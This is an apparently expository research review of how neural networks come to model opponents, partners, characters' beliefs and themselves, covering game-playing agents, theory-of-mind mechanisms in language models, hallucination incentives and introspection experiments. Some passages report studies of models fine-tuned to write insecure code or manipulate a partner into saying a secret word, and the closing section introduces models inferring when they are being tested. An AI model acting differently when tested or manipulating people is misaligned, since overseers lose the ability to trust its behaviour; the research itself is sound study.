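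Some of the best game-playing programs ignore their opponents' habits. Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus, which beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In one test it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, a very high rate against such players, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Each player had a fixed alias, so the professionals could study one another's tendencies, but Pluribus played the same strategy against everyone.

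The approach is based on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the rules favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. In matching pennies, that strategy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which can't win on average either. Poker is complicated enough that people make mistakes, and many of these lose money even to a program that isn't trying to exploit them. With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so Brown and Sandholm judge the approach by its results instead.

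Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself. In matching pennies, copies that learn well end up near fifty-fifty and can't predict each other's choices, so this kind of training gives little reward for modelling individuals. Brown and Sandholm also point out that known methods of exploiting opponents must play too many hands to be competitive against humans, and that a player who changes strategy to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable too. A player with a fixed strategy gives up whatever it could have won by exploiting its opponents' habits, like the 0.4 a round that a fifty-fifty Ann fails to win from a predictable Ben.

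A program can model what its opponent is hiding without modeling the opponent's habits. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which each player conceals the types of 40 pieces. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Ataraxos did not adapt to Niemeijer, although he had three weeks to adapt to it. A separate network estimates the types of the opponent's pieces. The designers trained this network on Ataraxos's games against itself, so its estimates reflect how Ataraxos would have played those pieces rather than anything particular to Niemeijer.

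Networks can also learn hidden features of poker from records of play. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on poker hand histories and decoded from it the rank of hands and their equity, a measure of how likely they are to win. They mainly used nonlinear probes, which may do some of the calculation themselves. Neither hand rank nor equity describes a player's habits.

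Poker gives a program a reason to represent its own strategy. Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and a player bets 1 more. If a third of such bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins 2 chips a third of the time and loses 1 chip otherwise, and so breaks even. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold every time. To get the ratio right, the player has to consider what it would have done with other cards. Pluribus therefore tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand, and works out a balanced strategy for all of them before it acts on the hand it holds. This representation of its own dispositions affects its behaviour, so it meets the working definition of a self-model except for the requirement that the system learn it, since Brown and Sandholm programmed it in.

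### Agents that learn how good their partners are

Equilibrium strategies are less useful when players have to coordinate. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which several lemonade sellers each pick a place on a ring and want to be far from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each seller works out an equilibrium alone, they probably won't end up evenly spaced, so it helps to know where these particular sellers tend to go.

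Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested two of the conditions from matching pennies separately. Their agent, an ordinary recurrent network, cooks soup with a partner in the video game Overcooked. Partners differ in how fast they prepare ingredients and how fast they serve soup. The agent can't observe these speeds directly, but it can assign its partner to either job at any time. The team rewarded the agent for delivering soup and, early in training, for intermediate steps such as putting onions in the pot, but not for modelling its partner.

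The team compared this agent with one that always trained with the same partner, and with one that met the full range of partners but couldn't assign their jobs. They paired all three with many different partners and trained linear probes to read the partners' speeds from the agents' memories. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy rose as the agents gained experience of their partners. It rose most for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs, and much less for the agent that couldn't assign jobs.

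This supports the idea that a partner's traits must affect the agent's best action. The evidence on variety is less clear, because the agent that had worked with only one partner encoded *more* about new partners' speeds than the agent that had worked with all of them but couldn't direct them. This is possibly because a partner's speed shows in how often it moves, so some trace of it enters any recurrent memory, whether or not the agent needs it. Probes on an untrained network would have shown how large that trace is.

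The agents' behaviour is better evidence that variety matters. Across five kitchens, the agent trained with varied partners earned more reward than the one trained with a single partner and did more to match partners to the jobs they were good at. In another experiment, the team trained an agent with partners that sometimes changed mid-episode. When they replaced a fast preparer with a fast server halfway through an episode, soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner from preparing to serving. The team also trained agents that could observe only their own square and what they were carrying. With varied partners, these agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 after training with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

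These agents adapt to their partners, but the team did not test whether changing the decoded speeds in an agent's memory would make it reassign its partner.

### Opponents that infer each other's strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play this game for 100 rounds at a time. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The program's probabilities were drawn at random for each game. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

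Agents came to cooperate with each other when they trained against a variety of opponents without being told which one they faced. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told their opponent's identity or strategy at the start. Both conditions were therefore necessary for this result.

Weis and colleagues explain in steps how agents come to cooperate. An agent that faces varied, unlabelled opponents learns to work out within a game how its opponent plays and to switch to the best reply. That makes it vulnerable to extortion, because a second agent can learn to reward its concessions just enough that it keeps making them. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The team tested each step separately. For example, they froze an adaptive agent and showed that a new agent trained against it learned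 to take the larger share of the reward.

All of this evidence is behavioural, and an agent could adapt in this way either by estimating its opponent's five probabilities or by following rules such as "if defection went unpunished, defect again". Probes for the five probabilities would help to distinguish the two.

### How language models track characters' beliefs

Language models encounter other agents mainly as people in text. What a character says or does next depends on what the character believes, so next-token prediction can reward tracking beliefs, much as it rewards tracking players' skill in chess transcripts. In the classic test from child psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look for the marble in the basket, but a model that tracks only the marble's location would predict the box.

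*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which linear probes on two models of about 7 billion parameters separately decoded what the main character believed and what was actually true. Later work has traced how such models produce their answers.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories and asked what the characters believed. For example, one character fills a bottle with beer, another fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what the second character believes the cup contains. They found that the model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. When it reaches the question, it first finds the label of the right drink ("second"), then looks back to retrieve the word "coffee".

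The evidence comes from an experiment in which the team copied activations from another story, where the right answer was the first drink, tea. When they copied activations from late layers, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from middle layers, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story and the right answer to neither question. The middle layers must therefore have carried the position of the answer instead of the word. If a story says that one character can see the other's actions, the model uses a further step of the same kind to add what that character saw.

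Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would favour this method because a model can't predict which questions will follow a story. Storing facts with labels makes them easy to find later, so the model doesn't have to work out the answer to every possible question in advance.

The stored facts don't seem to be marked as beliefs. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts in which Anna believes that a red cup is blue. They found a small set of directions in the activations that holds the colour. Changing these directions altered answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. Other directions, active at the question, determine which of the two colours the model reports, and changing them switched the answer between the real colour and the one Anna believes. The results held for three families of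 models with about 7 billion parameters.

Steele and colleagues also tested whether models can infer a belief from what a character saw. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or relied partly on which colour came last, while three with about 7 billion succeeded regardless of the order. All six models presumably met this demand in their training data, but the smaller ones had not learned to handle it reliably.

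Tracking what others believe may not be a specifically social demand. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with two other things that can go out of date: a photograph taken before an object moved, and a copied list in Python, where `b = a.copy()` keeps the old values after `a` changes, while `b = a` does not.

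In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads (the components that fetch information from earlier text) detected the mismatch in all three cases. Across heads, influence in the belief task correlated at 0.90 with influence in the code task. The team then took the change in activations that marks an outdated photograph and added it to the model's activations on prompts about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the alternative answer slightly more than the change taken from belief prompts did.

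Transfer in other directions was weaker. On photograph prompts, for example, the change taken from code had only 23% of the effect of the change taken from photographs. Some of the mechanism may therefore be specific to beliefs. But a model could learn much of what it needs to pass the Sally test from any text in which a record no longer matches what it records. By contrast, Sahin and colleagues note that one region of the human brain responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

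*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models which correctly predict another agent's mental state don't always act in line with that prediction. This fits the way they learn, since training on stories rewards a model for predicting a character's next move but never requires it to play against that character.

### Do social tasks produce self-models?

Attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and colleagues, proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. On this theory, the model helps the brain control its own attention and understand other people's. If so, social tasks might be one reason self-models develop.

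In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained image classifiers with and without an attention schema, an extra module that predicted the network's own attention scores and could switch some of them off. Accurate self-prediction made up 5% of the training score. They recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of the records. They then retrained the last part of another network, the receiver, to tell genuine records from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

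| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Sender without schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema made a network somewhat better at judging another's attention, but it did much more to make the network's own attention easy to judge. The larger effect may have little to do with self-prediction. The module that switched off some attention scores left a sparser pattern in the records, and scrambling may be easier to spot in a sparse pattern. A control network that could switch off scores without predicting them would show whether self-prediction contributes to the effect.

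Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour a picture together. Both networks earned reward for newly coloured pixels and lost some of it when they chose the same pixels on the same turn. The average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. The researchers infer that the schema made the network easier to predict. However, a network that colours few pixels is easy to avoid even without predicting its choices.

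In all these experiments, the designers built the schema and trained it directly. The results suggest that a self-model can help with a social task, but they don't show that social tasks cause networks to develop one.

An experiment without any social task comes closer to showing a self-model emerge. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, trained a lone agent to follow and catch a ball falling through a grid of random black pixels. The agent moved an attention window that removed the noise inside it, but nothing marked the window's edges. The researchers also gave the agent a second grid containing a black square the size of the window, which it could move separately. The square started in the same position as the window and, like the window, dropped one row per step. Nothing else linked the two, and the agent earned no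 reward for keeping them aligned.

The agent learned to use the square as a rough record of where its window was. A separate network could identify the window's position from the square alone 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random and 1.6% by chance. The agent also relied on the square to track the ball. When the researchers randomised the square's movements, the reward for tracking fell from 3.74 to 0.93 out of a possible 4.

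The square was most useful at intermediate noise levels. When every pixel outside the window was black, the agent could see the window directly, and randomising the square did little harm. Like the battery gauge, the square is useful even without other agents. The designers supplied a place to keep the record and a helpful starting point, and the agent learned how to use the record.

Matching pennies suggests when a social task might have the same effect. Ann can keep Ben from predicting her moves by playing fifty-fifty, and a network can learn to do that without representing anything about itself. But suppose Ann's hand sometimes sticks. In some sessions it shows heads 40% of the time regardless of her choice, and in others it does the same with tails. If she chooses fifty-fifty, the coin shows the favoured side 70% of the time, and Ben wins an average of 0.4 a round if he knows this. To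 even this out, she must choose the favoured side only one time in six, so she has to work out from her own past moves which way her hand is sticking. Competition makes the sticking matter, but she needs to track it because it is hidden and changes between sessions. None of these studies trained agents on a task like this.

### Predicting one's own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave classifiers a more direct form of self-prediction. Alongside the usual answer, such as which digit a picture shows, each network had to output the values of some of its own hidden activations. Training minimised

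$$w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i - a_i)^2,$$

where $L_c$ is the classification error, $a_i$ is an activation, $\hat a_i$ is the network's prediction of it, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of each part.

The networks trained on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews all became simpler. The weights in their final layer were more tightly clustered, and by one estimate they effectively used fewer parameters. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same and improved slightly on film reviews, but the smallest digit networks stopped classifying properly when self-prediction was weighted too heavily.

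The formula helps to explain why. Training can reduce the error by improving the prediction $\hat a_i$ or by changing the activation $a_i$ to make it easier to predict. For example, if a network always predicts half the true value of an activation, shrinking the activation from 2 to 1 reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.25. Self-prediction can therefore act as a *regulariser*, an addition to the training score that favours simpler solutions. Shrinking activations can't be the whole explanation, though. Smaller activations would normally need larger weights in the next layer to give the same answers, but those weights became more tightly clustered around small values.

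Premakumar and colleagues call this self-modelling, but it is hard to count as a self-model under the working definition. In the digit and film-review networks, the layer that made the predictions received the activations it had to predict, so it could do well by copying them. The classification did not depend on the predictions, and the researchers removed those outputs before measuring complexity. The remaining classifier was simpler, but there was no sign that it represented anything about itself.

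Self-prediction can require more than copying when the predictor lacks part of the answer, as in next-latent prediction. Even then, the information the network learns to store may not be about itself. Farrell and colleagues' attention schema is a better candidate for a self-model, because the same module that predicts attention also adjusts it. They did not test whether changing the predicted attention would change the adjustment.

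Two controls would help separate self-modelling from regularisation. Researchers could hold the target activations fixed during each update, so that training could improve the prediction only by changing the predictor. They could also train a network to predict a different network's activations. If this simplified the network as much as predicting its own activations does, the simplification would not depend on self-prediction.

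Premakumar and colleagues also suggest that networks which learn to predict themselves become easier for others to predict, and so make better partners. But they may become better partners in this way without any self-knowledge. If Ann and Ben both won whenever their coins matched, Ben's best partner would be an Ann who always played heads, and she could do that without representing her own habit.

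## What leads language models to represent their own knowledge and behaviour

The first stage of a language model's training, *pretraining*, gives it no obvious reason to represent itself, because the task is to predict text that people wrote. If a document says "My dog is called", the best prediction of the next word depends on facts about the author, not the model. Pretraining rewards modelling many different authors, much as training on a mixture of strong and weak chess games rewards estimating each player's skill.

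The same applies to ignorance. Suppose a biography is about to give the birthday of a chemist the model has never encountered. The biographer knew the date, so "I don't know" would be a poor prediction. The model does best by spreading its probability across every day of the year. If someone then uses the model to continue the text, it produces one of those dates, which is almost certainly wrong.

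*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum rate for errors of this kind. The derivation uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is roughly *calibrated*, meaning that statements it rates 70% likely are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration, because a model that gave its likelier statements too much probability could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities down.

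A calibrated model carries information about its own uncertainty, but anyone can read it from the model's output probabilities, so a representation of it would not be emergent by the criteria of Li and colleagues. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) add in *Looking Inward* that a model can be calibrated about the next word without being able to predict whether it will answer a question correctly.

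### From many authors to one assistant

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through several stages of further training, called *post-training*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and receives a score for each. After post-training, the model writes nearly everything in the voice of a single character.

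A single character's stable traits help to predict what it will say, but a model gains little from separately representing a trait that never changes. Similarly, a robot that always has the same legs can learn habits that rely on their length without representing it. Training can build the assistant's name and polite tone directly into its replies. Training is more likely to produce a self-model that represents whether the model can answer the current question, because that ability varies from question to question and the input doesn't state it.

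Imitation is a poor way to teach a model what it knows. An example reply that says "I don't know" reflects what its writer knew, so a model that imitates it may learn to decline questions it could have answered. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because it scores the model's own replies, and whether those are right depends on what the model can recall. But it rewards self-knowledge only if using that knowledge raises the model's score, and under many scoring rules it doesn't.

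### When it pays to know what one knows

Suppose a model faces two kinds of question in equal numbers. It has a 90% chance of answering the easy ones correctly and a 10% chance with the hard ones. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model's average score per question depends on the cost of a wrong answer:

| Policy | Wrong answer costs 0 | Wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
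| Answer everything | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Decline everything | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When mistakes cost nothing, guessing always pays, and a model that acts on its self-knowledge by declining the hard questions loses points. When a mistake costs 1 point, telling the two kinds of question apart is worth 0.4 points per question. In general, if the model's chance of being right is $p$ and a mistake costs $c$, answering beats declining when

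$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a cost of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, which was true of nine of the ten popular tests they examined. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above $t$. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%.

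Stating the threshold could also affect what the model has to represent. If the penalty is always 1, the model only needs to tell whether its confidence is above or below 50%. If the threshold varies between questions, it needs a finer estimate of its confidence, as with Nayebi's lotteries.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, designed its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge to remove the incentive to guess. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model answers wrongly, partially or not at all.

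A model's general capability is a poor predictor of its hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, with 79% of questions right. Its net score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57% (12 of the remaining 21). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each on their best settings. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%.

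The rate can also change quickly between models from the same developer. In September 2026, before the new version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A change in how OpenAI rewarded guessing could explain this, but the test results can't show the cause.

However, a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows what it knows. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0% and needs no self-knowledge. A model that always has a 75% chance of being right should answer everything under this scoring, and its rate would be 100% even if its confidence were perfectly accurate. Fable 5.2 was right in about 87% of the cases where its answer was definitely right or wrong, so many of its guesses may have been worth making. A better test of self-knowledge is whether a model declines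 the questions it would have got wrong.

### Training models to decline

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It describes a form of reinforcement learning that gives a model 1 point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. Before this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rarely declined a question. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. If it had declined at random, its accuracy on the rest would have stayed near 22%.

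Under this reward alone, the model would do best by declining every question, because admitting uncertainty always earns the point. It didn't do so, presumably because other parts of its training discouraged this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varied the reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

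These results show that training can make a model decline selectively, but the selection might depend only on the question. A model could learn that it is likely to get questions about obscure people wrong, and another model could learn the same thing about the first. Binder and colleagues recommend checking for this by training a second model to predict which questions the first will get right. If the first model has access to its own knowledge, it should predict its successes better than the second model can. Binder and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues that tried this on models at the level of GPT-3, with mixed but generally positive results.

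### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues applied the same test to other facts about a model's behaviour. They asked a model questions such as "What would be the second character of your output?" about a prompt that asked for the next animal in a list. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it that prompt in a separate conversation and checked whether its output matched its prediction.

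Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Each model was then fine-tuned on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on types of prompt that were not in the training data.

The important comparison was with a second model trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

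In another experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict its own answers. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and these data included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On prompts where its behaviour changed, GPT-4o predicted its new answers with 35.4% accuracy and its old ones with 21.7%. Its predictions had partly shifted to match its new behaviour, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about itself.

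Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own answer. Asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", it might first compute "Fuji", then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review, since they couldn't compute a whole review before answering. It would also explain why a second model is worse at predicting the first model's answers, because its own simulation might produce a different mountain.

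*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training data or learning tendencies may differ in how easily they learn to predict a given set of answers, whether or not either has access to itself. Binder and colleagues tested pairs in both directions, which rules out the possibility that one model is simply the better predictor, but not that similar models predict each other well. Comparing a model with others that resemble it to varying degrees would help separate the effect of similarity from that of self-access.

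Even if the simulation account is right, the model may not represent the answer as its own. The activations for "Fuji" could represent only a likely name for a mountain. One could check this by asking the model what a different model would say, where it has learned that the two disagree. A self-model should let it distinguish its own answer from the other model's.

Self-prediction also has practical limits. Llama 70B learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5%. Another model could apparently learn to predict this habit from examples just as well as Llama could.

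### Describing trained-in habits

A model can sometimes describe a habit it acquired in training, even though nobody trained it to describe itself. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 for models fine-tuned to make risky choices or write insecure code. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of those experiments and looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce the effect.

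In one experiment, the team fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller but certain rewards, then asked it questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" In another, they trained Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code and asked it how secure its code was. In the third, they trained Gemma-2-27B to manipulate a conversation partner into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", and asked it questions about which word it had learned to elicit.

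Fine-tuning that could only push the activations in one layer along a single direction was enough for the model to describe its habit in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of answers about code, and 66% and 56% of answers about the two secret words. Fine-tuning every layer with far more freedom gave 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%. Adding one fixed vector to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning, worked about as well as the restricted fine-tuning.

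A simple mechanism could produce both a model's habit and its accurate description of that habit. A vector that makes risk more attractive would lead the model to choose gambles and to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The model would give this answer without representing any fact about itself. Asking it about other people would be a useful control. If the vector also makes the model say that a cautious stranger prefers risk, the vector probably affects how the model treats risk in general.

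The vectors were also specific to each habit. Those for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and applying one to questions about the other produced matching self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning updated a general description of the model's character.

Dillon Plunkett's team used a test that is harder to pass by guessing from common knowledge. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), the team trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts, and the models then reported those weights accurately. An outsider can't guess random weights from the question, so the models must have used something they had learned about their own choices. But they may have stored those facts during training, without examining how they made each decision.

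### What an outsider could learn from the input

Li Ji-An and colleagues asked a Llama model about its activations more directly. They took a direction in the model's activations and labelled sentences by where the activations for each sentence fell along it. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

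Singh and colleagues found that the task didn't require this. A simple classifier that saw only the initial representations of the words, before the model had processed them in context, did at least as well as the model. The labels came from the model's activations, but those depend on the sentences, so the classifier could predict the labels from the text. When the team switched to a direction that didn't match any obvious feature of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

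The term *privileged access* refers to information about a model's internal states that the input alone doesn't supply. To test for it, an experimenter has to change those states while keeping the input the same.

### Noticing an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect concepts injected into their activations. To find a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, then added the vector on some trials and asked whether the model detected anything.

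Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with injection at the best layer and strength. To succeed, it had to identify the concept and report noticing an injected thought before it mentioned the concept word. Otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own writing. The Claude models in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by adding the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yeses. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, lean towards "yes" as much when asked "Can humans breathe underwater?" as when asked about the injection. Its apparent detection of injections was therefore a general bias towards "yes".

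Another concern is that the vector directly influences the words of the report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reduces this concern by switching off the injection before the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote anything. The model could still detect the earlier injection, so some trace of it must have remained in the activations.

Singh and colleagues accept that injections test for privileged access, but question what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, unusual internal states occurred only in trials with an injection. The team added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without an injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's main result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the models could also choose "the text was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that its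 activations had been manipulated, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

These models therefore seem to notice that something is odd without knowing where the oddity comes from. Noticing oddities helps models predict ordinary training text, which contains misprints and abrupt changes of topic that affect what comes next. Injected vectors occur only in experiments, so ordinary training gives models no reason to recognise them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) supports this explanation. In tests with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that the models could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying the concept behind it.

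A model that can't tell an injection from a strange prompt may still have a self-model. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it could represent its own state correctly without knowing what caused that state. They also couldn't test the Claude version that Lindsey used. Telling the two apart doesn't prove that a model has a self-model either. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size. That report would be accurate and would use privileged access, but the program would no more have a self-model than a robot that responds to its battery gauge.

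Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell if it meant to say something, which it might need to know in an ordinary conversation. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's previous reply and asked whether it had intended to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into its activations from before the reply, it was more likely to accept the word as intentional. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. But the injection would also make bread seem more relevant to the conversation, so the model might have been judging only whether the word fitted.

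### Before and after assistant training

Lindsey found that several pretrained models reported injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, found the same in the pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B, which reported detecting something in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. This would be expected of a model that continues the conversation as some author might have written it, since "Do you detect an injected thought?" could easily come from a story in which the answer is yes.

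To find out when the ability appears, the team tested a series of saved versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers have released the result of each training stage. They subtracted the rate of false alarms from the rate of detection, so a model that couldn't tell the difference would score zero:

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
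| After supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| After preference training | +9.8 |
| Preference training applied directly to the pretrained model | +8.4 |
| Preference training with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |

The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Imitating only the preferred replies didn't help, so the model seems to need the comparison between good and bad replies. The subject of the replies mattered less, since training on any one subject area gave the model at least some ability to discriminate, and removing any one left the ability intact.

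The team traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. After preference training, a group of features in late layers makes the model answer "no" by default. Different injected vectors activate different features in earlier layers, which suppress this default. The pretrained model lacks this circuit, so preference training may mainly have taught the model to say "no" unless it finds evidence to the contrary.

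Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability it makes usable. When the team removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate for injected thoughts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The team suspects that training models to deny having thoughts also makes them deny detecting injected ones.

Gemma's performance also depended on the role it played, and was best in its usual role as the assistant. With the roles reversed or removed, it still detected some injections and gave no false alarms. But in a story about a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, it claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there. This fits the idea that post-training ties self-reports to one character, while reports by other characters still depend on what suits the story.

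Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a pretrained model can report some changes to its activations. They gave versions of OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into the activations for one of them, and asked the model which sentence had changed. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. For each version, they also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence.

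| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| End of pretraining | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The results probably differ from the earlier ones because the question was asked in a different format. When a model has to pick one of nine sentences, a general tendency to say yes or no doesn't affect its choice. Rubin and colleagues point out that they didn't test yes-or-no detection, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about preference training. Together, the two studies suggest that pretraining is enough for a model to use this information in a forced choice, and that preference training helps it say whether there is anything to report.

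The 89.6% figure depends on a favourable setting, in which the team injected the first layer with a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector. When they injected the seventh layer with a vector of the same relative strength, the model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

They also found that a probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time before any training, compared with 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. A random network passes enough information from one position to the next for a trace of the injection to survive. Training can't have selected for a trace that exists in an untrained network, so a successful probe is especially weak evidence of a self-model here. Training instead changed the model's ability to use the trace in its answers.

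### Knowledge of being tested or trained

Researchers call a model's knowledge of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing or training it, *situational awareness*. A model can often infer these circumstances from the input, as an outsider would. For instance, an exam-style question or an implausible scenario suggests a test, and published text about AI explains how developers run tests.

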